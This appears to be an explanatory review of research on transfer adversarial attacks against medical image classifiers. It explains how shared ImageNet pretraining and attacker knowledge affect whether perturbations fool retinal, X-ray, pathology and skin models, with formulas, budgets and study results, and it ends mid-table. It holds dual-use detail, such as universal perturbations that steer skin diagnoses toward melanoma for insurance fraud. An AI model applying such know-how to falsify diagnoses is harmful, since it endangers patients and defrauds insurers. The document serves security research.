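# How shared ImageNet pretraining and attacker knowledge affect the transfer of adversarial examples to medical image classifiers

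## Transfer attacks, ImageNet pretraining and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A medical classifier might detect diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina, or a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and the altered image usually looks unchanged to a doctor. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes who might have a motive to do this. If an insurer paid for skin surgery only after a model had confirmed the diagnosis, a dishonest dermatologist could add noise to the photograph so that the model confirmed it.

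To compute the right noise directly, the dermatologist needs the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a vendor has no reason to hand those over. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains their own model for the same task (the surrogate), uses its weights to compute altered images that it misclassifies, and submits those images to the real classifier (the target). The images transfer if the target misclassifies them too. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that the method works on commercial services. With only 800 queries to each service, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's.

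The images may not transfer. According to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, success depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries (the dividing lines between its classes) match the target's, and on whether the attack finds weaknesses that other models share. An attacker can try to make the two models alike by starting from the same public weights, copying the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) or collecting the same or similar training images. Researchers disagree about how much each of these helps attacks transfer to medical classifiers.

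### Computing the altered image

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),\, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the network and $\theta$ is its weights. The loss $L$ grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as its value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to its sign, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The method therefore shifts each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. In a transfer attack, $f$ and $\theta$ belong to the surrogate.

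Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small shift does harm. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 input values, so even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, many invisible shifts in the right directions add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

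Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with the same symbols as above:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ steps, starting from the original or a random point close to it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, here those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ clips any pixel whose change exceeds $\epsilon$ back to that limit. Because the method recomputes the gradient at each step, it usually degrades the surrogate's performance more than a single step does, but it may not do the same to the target.

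*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) is the main controlled study of medical transfer attacks. It used both methods, the second with 20 steps of 0.01. The budget was 0.02 on pixel intensities running from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the range, or about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. The researchers tried six budgets between 0.01 and 0.06 and chose the largest that still looked subtle on all three image types (retinal photographs, X-rays and pathology slides), although it was already visible on X-rays. The study's first authors judged this by comparing altered and original images side by side, without a panel of doctors. Finlayson and colleagues also report a budget of 0.02, but without an intensity scale. If theirs ran from 0 to 1, the same budget would allow twice the change, about 5 grey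 levels.

### Measuring success

Medical studies mostly report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient's image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy patient's. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Under attack the AUC can fall well below 0.5, because the attacker knows each image's correct label and can lower sick patients' scores and raise healthy patients' scores until the healthy patients tend to score higher.

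Retained AUC is the AUC under attack as a percentage of the AUC on clean images, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 gives a retained AUC of 50%. It helps compare models with different clean AUCs, but it can mislead, because a classifier reduced to guessing retains 56% if it started at 0.90 and 67% if it started at 0.75.

Other studies count labels. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, use the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes:

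$$R_f = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} I\big(C(x) \neq C(x+\rho)\big)$$

where $X$ is the set of test images, $|X|$ their number, $C(x)$ the label that the classifier assigns, $\rho$ the perturbation, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The fooling rate takes the model's own earlier answer as its reference, so a mistake that the attack happens to correct still counts as a success. The untargeted success rate in Suya and colleagues counts departures from the true label, among images that the model had classified correctly.

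A targeted attack aims to make a classifier assign images to one chosen class, and its success rate is the share of images assigned to that class. This share includes images that the classifier would have put there without an attack. In the data of Minagi and colleagues, the rate without an attack was already about 50% for either class of chest X-ray and about 65% for ordinary moles, but about 10% for melanoma. A targeted success rate of 70% would therefore show little effect for moles, an increase of about 5 percentage points, but a large one for melanoma, about 60 points.

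No formula converts one of these measures into another. If a perturbation lowers every image's disease score by the same amount, and all the scores fall below the threshold for a diagnosis, the AUC is unchanged because the scores keep their order. But with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a previously accurate classifier would now have a fooling rate of about 50% and be useless in the clinic. Conversely, when Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches made from other real X-rays onto their test X-rays, accuracy stayed at 92.1% while AUC dropped to 0.539, close to guessing. This can happen when most of the test images belong to one class.

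### Pretraining and fine-tuning

With random initialization, a network's weights start as random numbers, and everything it learns comes from the medical images. With ImageNet pretraining, the developer downloads weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The developer then replaces the last layer, which outputs those 1,000 classes, with a new one for the diagnoses of interest, and continues training on medical images. This continued training, called fine-tuning, can adjust every layer, or it can keep the pretrained part (the backbone) fixed and adjust only the last layers.

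The usual reason for pretraining on ImageNet is a shortage of medical data. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) explains that a network trained from scratch on a few thousand scans may never learn good features. By 2019 the practice was close to universal. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it helped. On a retinal dataset of around two hundred thousand images, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a standard network with some 24 million weights, only from 96.4% to 96.7%. With 5,000 images it raised the AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%, while smaller networks gained 0.1 to 0.3 points. Results on chest X-rays were mixed. Pretrained networks did train faster, which is a separate reason to use them.

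Later work finds larger benefits in some cases. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) reports gains of 9 to 18% on colour photographs of the retina but 5% on optical coherence tomography, which produces grey cross-sections of the retina. The gains were largest on the tasks where models did worst. That may explain much of the difference from the result of Raghu and colleagues, whose retinal models had little room to improve. Developers can also now start from models pretrained on medical images instead of ImageNet, and these do clearly better than general models when only a final layer is trained on chest X-rays. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.964 for the best medical model and about 0.87 for two general ones at detecting a collapsed lung.

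ImageNet weights matter to an attacker because anyone can download them. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all the most successful published medical classifiers came from a small set of pretrained ImageNet models. They suggested, without testing the idea, that this similarity could make transferable attacks easier to build.

Training images are often just as easy to get. Six public datasets recur in this research:

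| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle diabetic retinopathy | 88,702 colour photographs of the retina | Grade diabetic damage |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 frontal chest X-rays | Detect 14 kinds of abnormality |
| CheXpert | About 200,000 chest X-rays | Detect chest conditions such as fluid around the lungs |
| PatchCamelyon | 327,680 small patches from lymph node slides | Detect spread of breast cancer |
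| ISIC | A growing public archive of magnified skin photographs | Tell melanoma from harmless lesions |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 magnified skin photographs | Sort lesions into seven classes |

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the target model, and five items matter here. The first is initialization, meaning whether the target started from ImageNet weights or random ones. The second is the target's architecture. The third is training data, where the attacker may have the same images the target was trained on, different images from the same source, or images from another source. The fourth is the target's weights after training. An attacker who knows that the target started from a public ImageNet model knows its initial weights but not how fine-tuning changed them. The fifth is query access, which lets the attacker submit test images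 and see the target's outputs before the real attempt. How useful the queries are depends on whether the system returns only a label, a label with a confidence score, or scores for every class.

The usual labels for attacks group these items together. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query it, and grey-box for anything in between. Bortsova and colleagues call their attacks black-box because the attacker never sees the target's weights. By NIST's definitions, many of their experiments are grey-box, because the surrogate shares the target's architecture or training images. However, their attacker cannot query the target at all, whereas NIST's black-box attacker may be able to.

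| Item | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Bortsova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Known | May be known | Unknown | Same or different |
| Architecture | Known | May be known | Unknown | Same or different |
| Training data | Known | May be known | Unknown | Same images, or others from the same source |
| Final weights | Known | Sometimes known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Queries | Hardly needed | Varies | Often allowed | Forbidden |

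Suya and colleagues use a finer scheme, which separates query access, the feedback that queries return, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data, and treats the availability of pretrained models as a further question. It is still too coarse for medical images in one respect, because it puts an attacker who has the target's own training images in the same class as one who has fresh images from the same source. No attack in their survey assumed plentiful data that overlapped only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They thought this situation was common in practice, and gave the example of an attacker who uses ImageNet pictures to attack an unknown medical classifier.

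### The first medical studies

Three papers from 2018 showed that adversarial examples transfer between medical models. Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks for three tasks and attacked each one with adversarial examples made on a separately trained network of the same design. AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.002 on retinal photographs, from 0.937 to 0.014 on chest X-rays and from 0.858 to 0.071 on skin images. White-box attacks lowered AUC only slightly further, to 0.000 on all three tasks.

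*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) reported a much milder result. They trained two different architectures from scratch on ChestX-ray14 and attacked each with adversarial examples made on the other. With the standard versions of both networks, gradient-based attacks lowered AUC from 0.75 and 0.77 to between 0.40 and 0.52, which is close to chance (0.5) and far from a complete inversion (0).

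The difference between the two chest X-ray results can't be credited to pretraining, because too much else differed. Only the first pair of networks shared an architecture. One task was to find a collapsed lung, while the other was to find any disease, with a test set of just 200 images. The attacks also differed. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate, and an image that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may easily fail to cross another model's.

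In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) varied the architecture but kept the initialization fixed, fine-tuning three ImageNet-pretrained networks on 1,300 skin images in ten classes. The accuracy of the compact MobileNet fell from 80% to 21% on fast gradient sign images computed on another MobileNet, and to 28% and 34% on images computed on two larger architectures, so changing the architecture gave little protection against this attack. Two other attack methods, which make smaller or more localized changes, transferred much less, leaving MobileNet's accuracy between 66% and 74%. Because the experiment included no randomly initialized networks, it can't show whether the shared ImageNet pretraining contributed to the strong transfer.

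Bortsova and colleagues point out that all three papers also used the same training data for the surrogate and the target, which an attacker would be unlikely to have if the target was trained on a hospital's private archive. The evidence that different data weakens transfer came from a 2013 experiment with simple networks that read handwritten digits. There was even less evidence on initialization. Every earlier study that the group knew of, medical or otherwise, had paired pretrained models with pretrained ones or randomly initialized models with randomly initialized ones, and none had compared the two kinds of pair.

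## The case that shared ImageNet weights drive transfer

Bortsova and colleagues compared transfer between two pretrained networks with transfer between two randomly initialized ones, which earlier studies had not done. They expected adversarial examples to transfer better between the pretrained networks, because these might all retain some of what they learned from ImageNet. Their results supported this strongly on retinal photographs and more weakly on chest X-rays, but they found the opposite on pathology slides.

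### The experiment

The group used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which other researchers had already used successfully on such images. For each medical task, they trained four networks of each architecture, two from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. They needed two of each kind because the surrogate and the target must be separate networks, even when they share an architecture and a type of initial weights. All eight networks for a task were trained on the same images, so differences in training data can't explain differences in transfer.

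| Task | Images for training and validation | Test images | What the networks had to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 39,030 | 10,644 | Diabetic damage of stage 2 or above, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Chest X-ray | 43,657 | 25,596 | 14 kinds of abnormality, or "no finding" |
| Pathology | 147,456 | 32,768 | Cancer spread in the centre of the patch |

Pretrained networks of the same architecture began from identical weights. Pretrained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks can't share weights because their layers differ, but both had learned from ImageNet. The randomly initialized networks each began from different random weights.

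The group then attacked every kind of target with every kind of surrogate, using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 0.02. Each AUC below is an average over both attacks and both architectures, with retained AUC in brackets.

| Images | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Clean AUC | Attacked, same architecture | Attacked, different architecture |
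|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.00 (0%) | 0.24 (25%) |
| Retina | ImageNet | Random | 0.94 | 0.80 (85%) | 0.86 (92%) |
| Retina | Random | Random | 0.86 | 0.44 (51%) | 0.55 (64%) |
| Retina | Random | ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.63 (74%) | 0.71 (83%) |
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.31 (40%) | 0.50 (65%) |
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | Random | 0.78 | 0.55 (71%) | 0.59 (76%) |
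| Chest X-ray | Random | Random | 0.75 | 0.48 (64%) | 0.64 (86%) |
| Chest X-ray | Random | ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.63 (83%) | 0.65 (86%) |
| Pathology | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.61 (70%) | 0.75 (86%) |
| Pathology | ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.71 (82%) | 0.75 (86%) |
| Pathology | Random | Random | 0.87 | 0.41 (47%) | 0.71 (82%) |
| Pathology | Random | ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.60 (69%) | 0.69 (80%) |

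When both models had the same architecture, attacks transferred better between pretrained pairs, which retained 0% of their AUC on retinal photographs and 40% on X-rays, than between random pairs, which retained 51% and 64%. Pretrained pairs also transferred better when the architectures differed, retaining 25% and 65%, against 64% and 86% for random pairs. Strong transfer therefore does not require identical starting weights, at least on retinal photographs. On pathology slides, random pairs transferred better. They retained 47% against 70% for pretrained pairs with the same architecture, and 82% against 86% with different architectures.

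An AUC that rounds to 0.00 means that the classifier still scored the sick patient above the healthy one in fewer than 1 in 200 pairs. At any diagnostic threshold, it would then misclassify nearly all of the sick patients, nearly all of the healthy ones, or both. A classifier that still flagged half of the sick patients and cleared half of the healthy ones would have an AUC of at least 0.25, because it would put at least a quarter of the pairs in the right order. The AUC of 0.00 applies when someone has altered every image in the test set, whereas a dishonest doctor would alter only their own patients' images.

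Pairs in which only one model was pretrained help to rule out another explanation, that pretrained targets are more fragile whatever the surrogate. Fragility does not explain the retinal results, where pretrained targets kept 85% of their AUC against randomly initialized surrogates of the same architecture but none of it against pretrained ones. On X-rays, it may account for part of the effect. When the architectures differed, randomly initialized surrogates left randomly initialized targets with 86% of their AUC and pretrained targets with 76%. Pretrained surrogates left pretrained targets with 65%. About half of the gap between random and pretrained pairs was therefore present when only the target was pretrained.

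A mismatch also hurts an attacker who wrongly assumes the target was pretrained. Pretrained surrogates did worse than randomly initialized ones against randomly initialized targets of the same architecture, leaving 74% instead of 51% on retinal images, 83% instead of 64% on X-rays and 69% instead of 47% on pathology slides. When the architectures differed, pretrained surrogates did worse only on retinal images.

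### Consistency across architectures and attacks

Averages over two architectures and two attacks could hide a single extreme result. In the supplement, Bortsova and colleagues give the AUC for each combination, which allows eight comparisons per image type. The table shows the retained AUC of the pretrained pair first and that of the matching random pair second.

| Target and surrogate | Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
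|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 attacked from Inception-v3 | Fast gradient sign | 0% / 32% | 40% / 55% | 79% / 56% |
| Inception-v3 attacked from Inception-v3 | Projected gradient descent | 0% / 57% | 44% / 54% | 85% / 52% |
| Inception-v3 attacked from DenseNet-121 | Fast gradient sign | 33% / 59% | 60% / 79% | 92% / 86% |
| Inception-v3 attacked from DenseNet-121 | Projected gradient descent | 29% / 69% | 66% / 80% | 94% / 89% |
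| DenseNet-121 attacked from Inception-v3 | Fast gradient sign | 21% / 59% | 62% / 88% | 80% / 74% |
| DenseNet-121 attacked from Inception-v3 | Projected gradient descent | 17% / 69% | 72% / 94% | 80% / 80% |
| DenseNet-121 attacked from DenseNet-121 | Fast gradient sign | 1% / 53% | 36% / 71% | 56% / 42% |
| DenseNet-121 attacked from DenseNet-121 | Projected gradient descent | 0% / 62% | 38% / 75% | 61% / 38% |

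Transfer was stronger between pretrained networks in all eight retinal comparisons, by 26 to 62 percentage points, and in all eight X-ray comparisons, by 10 to 37 points. On pathology slides it was weaker in seven comparisons and equal in one.

On retinal photographs, projected gradient descent always transferred less well than the single-step attack between randomly initialized networks, but at least as well between pretrained ones. Pretraining therefore helped the iterative attack more, and someone who tested only randomly initialized networks could have concluded that iterating was not worthwhile on these images.

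These eight comparisons reuse the same few trained networks, so they are not independent experiments. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the effect comes from a quirk of one architecture or one attack method. It is weaker evidence against luck in training. Measuring that would require repeating the whole experiment several times, and the published tables do not report variation across such repetitions. The gaps on retinal images are so large that luck is a poor explanation, but the smaller differences on pathology slides, such as 80% against 74%, could more easily be due to luck.

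The supplement's X-ray table also contains a misprint. It lists an AUC of 0.8 and a retained AUC of 91% for a randomly initialized DenseNet-121 attacked with the fast gradient sign method from a pretrained DenseNet-121. The clean AUC was 0.75, so 91% of it is about 0.68. Using 0.68 also gives the average of 0.63 reported in the main results, while 0.8 would give 0.66. The error does not affect the comparisons above because the two networks were initialized differently.

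### Noise as an alternative explanation

Any noise can degrade a classifier, so a fall in AUC does not by itself prove that the attack's pattern caused it. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the perturbation values among the pixels. This keeps the amount of noise the same but destroys the pattern.

At the budget of 0.02, the shuffled noise had almost no effect. It lowered retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.85, while the intact perturbations lowered it to 0.44 with the fast gradient sign method and 0.56 with projected gradient descent. On X-rays, the shuffled noise left AUC at 0.75, while the two attacks lowered it to 0.55 and 0.57. On pathology slides, the shuffled noise left AUC at 0.87, while both attacks lowered it to 0.56.

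Image damage from noise alone matters more at larger perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.06, shuffled noise from the single-step attack lowered the AUC to 0.73 on retinal images and 0.72 on X-rays. The AUC of one retinal network, a DenseNet-121 attacked from another DenseNet-121, fell to 0.66. An experiment at such a budget would overstate transfer if it had no noise control. The pathology networks showed no loss from shuffled noise at any budget.

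The group ran this control only on randomly initialized networks, not on the pretrained ones, where the effect was largest. Two other results mostly make up for this. Random noise can at worst reduce a classifier to guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.50, so it can't explain AUCs of 0.00, 0.24 or 0.31. Perturbations from randomly initialized surrogates, which obeyed the same pixel limit, also left pretrained retinal targets with 85% to 92% of their AUC, so these targets can't be very sensitive to noise. The evidence is weaker for pretrained X-ray networks of different architectures, whose AUC of 0.50 is no worse than guessing.

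In the same experiment, a larger perturbation budget only partly made up for the lack of shared pretrained weights. On retinal images, raising the budget to 0.06 lowered the average AUC of randomly initialized targets to 0.33 with the single-step attack and 0.34 with the iterative one. Pretrained targets averaged 0.12 at a third of that budget. Only one randomly initialized pair, two Inception-v3 networks, came close to a complete inversion, with projected gradient descent at 0.06 lowering the AUC to 0.07.

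### The reversal on pathology slides

On pathology slides, two networks trained from random initialization were more vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples than two pretrained networks were. Most of this reversal comes from pairs with the same architecture, where the gap was 14 to 33 percentage points, compared with at most 6 for pairs with different architectures.

Against a pretrained pathology model of the same architecture, a pretrained surrogate was never clearly a worse choice than a randomly initialized one. When both target and surrogate were DenseNet-121s, the pretrained surrogate left the target with 56% and 61% of its AUC under the two attacks, compared with 80% and 85% for the random surrogate. When both were Inception-v3s, the surrogate's initialization changed the result by at most one percentage point. The reversal arises because attacks transferred so well between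 randomly initialized pathology networks of the same architecture, leaving a DenseNet-121 target with as little as 38% of its AUC.

The reversal also depended on the training set. The group trained targets on only a tenth of the usual images, about 15,000 for pathology, and surrogates on a separate, larger set. Pretrained pathology pairs with the same architecture retained 93% and random pairs 96%, so pretraining slightly helped the attack. Hardly any attack on pathology slides worked in this setting, and the 3-point difference may mean little, but the result does show that the reversal is not a fixed property of pathology images. The retinal effect persisted, with pretrained pairs retaining 15% and random pairs 99%.

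### Transfer and the accuracy gained from pretraining

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that transfer was higher where pretraining improved performance on clean images more. Pretraining raised the clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal images, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on pathology slides. The transfer advantage of pretrained pairs over randomly initialized pairs with the same architecture was 51 percentage points on retinal images, 24 on X-rays and minus 23 on pathology slides. If this relation holds generally, a developer could estimate the added risk by training a model with and without pretraining and comparing the clean scores.

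Three datasets are weak evidence for such a rule, because two unrelated quantities would still put them in the same order one time in six. The datasets also differ in other ways that could matter, including image type, number of classes and size. The retinal networks had the fewest training images and the pathology networks by far the most, so the pattern could equally mean that more medical training gradually removes the effect of shared starting weights.

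The results for individual architectures only partly support the rule. On X-rays, DenseNet-121 gained 0.03 from pretraining and Inception-v3 gained 0.01, and the transfer advantage was larger between DenseNet-121 networks. The same was true on retinal images, where the gains were 0.09 and 0.07, respectively. The pathology results contradict the rule, because Inception-v3 gained 0.01 and DenseNet-121 gained nothing, yet the reversal was stronger for Inception-v3. Gains of 0.01 are close to rounding error, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

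The experiment with small training sets fits the rule less well. Pretraining lowered the average clean AUC on pathology slides from 0.81 to 0.79, so under the rule adversarial examples should have transferred less well between pretrained pairs than between random ones, but they transferred slightly better. On X-rays, pretraining raised the clean AUC by 0.05, more than it did with the full training set, yet the transfer advantage shrank from 24 points to 15. The comparison is confounded because the surrogate and target no longer shared training images, but a rule that reliably predicted risk should have held despite this change.

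The retinal result may also depend on how much medical data the developer has. With about five times as many retinal images, Raghu and colleagues gained only 0.3 percentage points of AUC from ImageNet weights, compared with the 8 points here. If adversarial examples transfer less when ImageNet weights help less, classifiers from developers with that much data should be far less exposed than those in the 0% result. Testing this would require repeating the same pairings on a larger retinal collection.

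### Later medical studies

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison on medical images, but some earlier evidence fits its results. Finlayson and colleagues had already seen a near-total inversion on retinal images between two pretrained ResNet-50 networks, so the inversion is not peculiar to one research group or to two architectures. On chest X-rays, they measured an AUC of 0.014, much lower than the 0.31 that Bortsova and colleagues measured between pretrained networks of the same design. Finlayson and colleagues tested a single diagnosis and may have used a larger perturbation budget, so the size of the X-ray effect probably depends a good deal on the set-up.

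Among later studies, the one by Minagi and colleagues came closest to testing whether shared ImageNet weights drive transfer. They trained Inception-v3 from random weights on three medical tasks, but attacked these networks with perturbations made from natural images instead of using a medical surrogate.

Most later work used only pretrained networks. In *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet50 and an EfficientNet-B0 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They then tested EfficientNet-B0 on adversarial examples from ResNet50. With the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.05, EfficientNet-B0 scored 50.06% and ResNet50 scored 68.36%. They attribute the difference to architecture and describe ResNet50 as the more robust network.

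This result is hard to accept as evidence of strong transfer. An attack computed on ResNet50 should normally harm ResNet50 most, but this one harmed EfficientNet-B0 more. At that budget EfficientNet-B0 labelled every image in the table as COVID-19, which could also happen if the noise alone pushed all the images towards one class. Akhtom and colleagues ran no noise control, and their tables give no accuracy on clean images. The number of images also changes with the budget, from 5,259 to 3,315 and 2,220 under projected gradient descent. The largest number equals the size of their fine-tuning set, so they appear to have attacked images the networks had been fine-tuned on. They cite Bortsova and colleagues for the claim that pretraining increases transfer, but they could not test it because they had no randomly initialized networks.

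*Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* has a similar limit. It used only one surrogate, a VGG-19 (an older standard network) with ImageNet weights, which was enough because the study was about a defence.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues took six DenseNet-121 networks trained on different X-ray collections and attacked each one with adversarial examples made on the others. They did not compare ImageNet initialization with random initialization. Their review of the field helps explain why replications are so scarce. Of 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, only five considered an attacker with less than full access to the target, and none used more than one X-ray dataset.

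The largest recent experiment is no more informative about initialization. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran 3,500 combinations of model, attack, budget and dataset, covering skin, retina, pathology and chest X-ray images. They loaded seven networks with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical tasks. A network that has never learned to tell skin lesions apart will mislabel most of them without any attack, and Curl and colleagues count every image that is wrong after the perturbation as a success. If many of these errors were there before the attack, that would explain why a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised the transfer success rate between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. This explanation is more likely than Curl and colleagues' interpretation that success and perturbation size are separate properties.

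For pathology, newer evidence concerns foundation models, large general-purpose backbones that developers reuse for many diagnostic tasks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a perturbation computed on one such model, UNI2-h, and tested on seven models in total, each with a fixed backbone and a simple classifier trained on its features. The perturbation substantially reduced accuracy even on models that weren't used to compute it. Pathology classifiers are thus not generally resistant to transfer, whatever the reason for the reversal. But the study used a different kind of attack and model, and it can't show whether the reversal would recur because it included no networks trained from random weights.

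Outside medicine, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer, though its strength varied with the attack method.

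## The case that public weights are enough without medical images

Bortsova and colleagues gave their attacker tens of thousands of medical images to train a surrogate on. A stronger view is that the attacker doesn't need medical images. If fine-tuning leaves a network close to the public one it started from, anyone can download the public weights and use them to attack it, and a hospital gains little by keeping its images private. The best-known medical study used as evidence for this view supports only part of it, because the attacker used no medical images but did have the finished classifier's weights.

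### Perturbations made from everyday photographs

In most of the attacks above, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern computed once and added to every image, so a dishonest dermatologist could reuse it for every patient. Minagi and colleagues reasoned that a fine-tuned ImageNet network should still process everyday photographs and medical images in similar ways, so a pattern that changes its classifications of dogs and cars might also change its classifications of moles.

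The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for three tasks: sorting skin lesions into seven classes, sorting optical coherence tomography scans of the retina into four, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. To make a perturbation, they started with a blank pattern and went through 100,000 ImageNet photographs in random order. They computed fast gradient sign steps against the medical classifier and added them to the pattern, keeping its total size below a limit. Everyday photographs have no correct diagnosis, so the attack tries to change whatever diagnosis the classifier gives them.

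Minagi and colleagues express the norm of a perturbation as a percentage of the average norm of an image in the dataset. The image dimensions and average norms appear in an earlier study of the same tasks by Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. By those figures, a 4% perturbation corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels out of 255 on skin images and 5 on X-rays. On retinal scans, the limit was 8% and applied to the largest change, which allows about 20 grey levels. Minagi and colleagues describe these perturbations as almost imperceptible, but they are larger than Bortsova and colleagues allowed, which was only about 2.5 grey levels.

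At 4%, the perturbations changed the diagnosis of fine-tuned Inception V3 networks on about 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays. At 8%, they changed the diagnosis on about 60% of retinal scans. Photographs from Open Images, another public collection, gave similar results to those from ImageNet, except on retinal scans, where the rate was about 40%. The architecture mattered most on skin images, where the rate was about 70% for ResNet50 and between 30% and 50% for VGG16.

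The 50% fooling rate on chest X-rays means that the classifier missed most of the pneumonia, because half of the test patients had the disease and the pattern made the classifier call most X-rays normal. The classifier labelled about 80% of everyday photographs as pneumonia, so the easiest way to change many labels was to turn "pneumonia" into "normal". The resulting pattern had the same effect on real X-rays. On skin images, the pattern pushed most diagnoses towards melanoma, which is what the dishonest dermatologist would want.

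### Choosing the diagnosis

Minagi and colleagues also made targeted perturbations. The table gives the share of test images that each network assigned to the chosen diagnosis, first with a perturbation made from ImageNet photographs and then with random noise of the same size.

| Chosen diagnosis | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: ordinary mole | 98.8% / 64.1% | 96.2% / 70.2% | 86.6% / 73.3% |
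| Skin: melanoma | 97.1% / 14.5% | 96.0% / 11.8% | 10.5% / 8.8% |
| Retinal scan: normal | 98.2% / 27.6% | 99.7% / 29.3% | 92.3% / 26.5% |
| Retinal scan: abnormal blood vessels | 99.2% / 26.5% | 35.5% / 26.1% | 98.3% / 25.4% |
| Chest X-ray: normal | 97.6% / 55.7% | 100% / 54.4% | 95.7% / 54.8% |
| Chest X-ray: pneumonia | 60.0% / 45.0% | 75.3% / 46.1% | 72.3% / 44.1% |

The attack on VGG16 for melanoma failed almost completely, reaching 10.5% compared with 8.8% for noise. The article's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but that must be a slip, because the same sentence lists ResNet50 among the successes and the table gives it 96.0%. VGG16 could still be fooled, since a perturbation made from medical images reached 97.6% on it.

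Perturbations made from medical images had success rates of at least 97% in all 18 combinations of network and diagnosis. Those made from ImageNet photographs reached at least 86% in 13 combinations, but only between 10.5% and 75.3% in the other five. An attacker without medical images therefore could not count on success for a particular network and diagnosis.

Minagi and colleagues suggest that the attack on pneumonia was weak because the classifier already labelled most everyday photographs as pneumonia, which left the algorithm little to learn from. They apply the same explanation to normal retinal scans, but the attack reached 92% to 99.7% there, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

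### Networks trained from random weights

To test whether ImageNet weights caused the weakness, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception V3 from random weights on the same three tasks and doubled the size of the perturbations. The table compares the fooling rates of these networks with those of the pretrained ones. For the pretrained networks, the figures for medical images come from Hirano and colleagues. Perturbation sizes are listed in the order skin images, retinal scans, chest X-rays.

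| Target's start | Source of the perturbation | Size | Skin | Retinal scan | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
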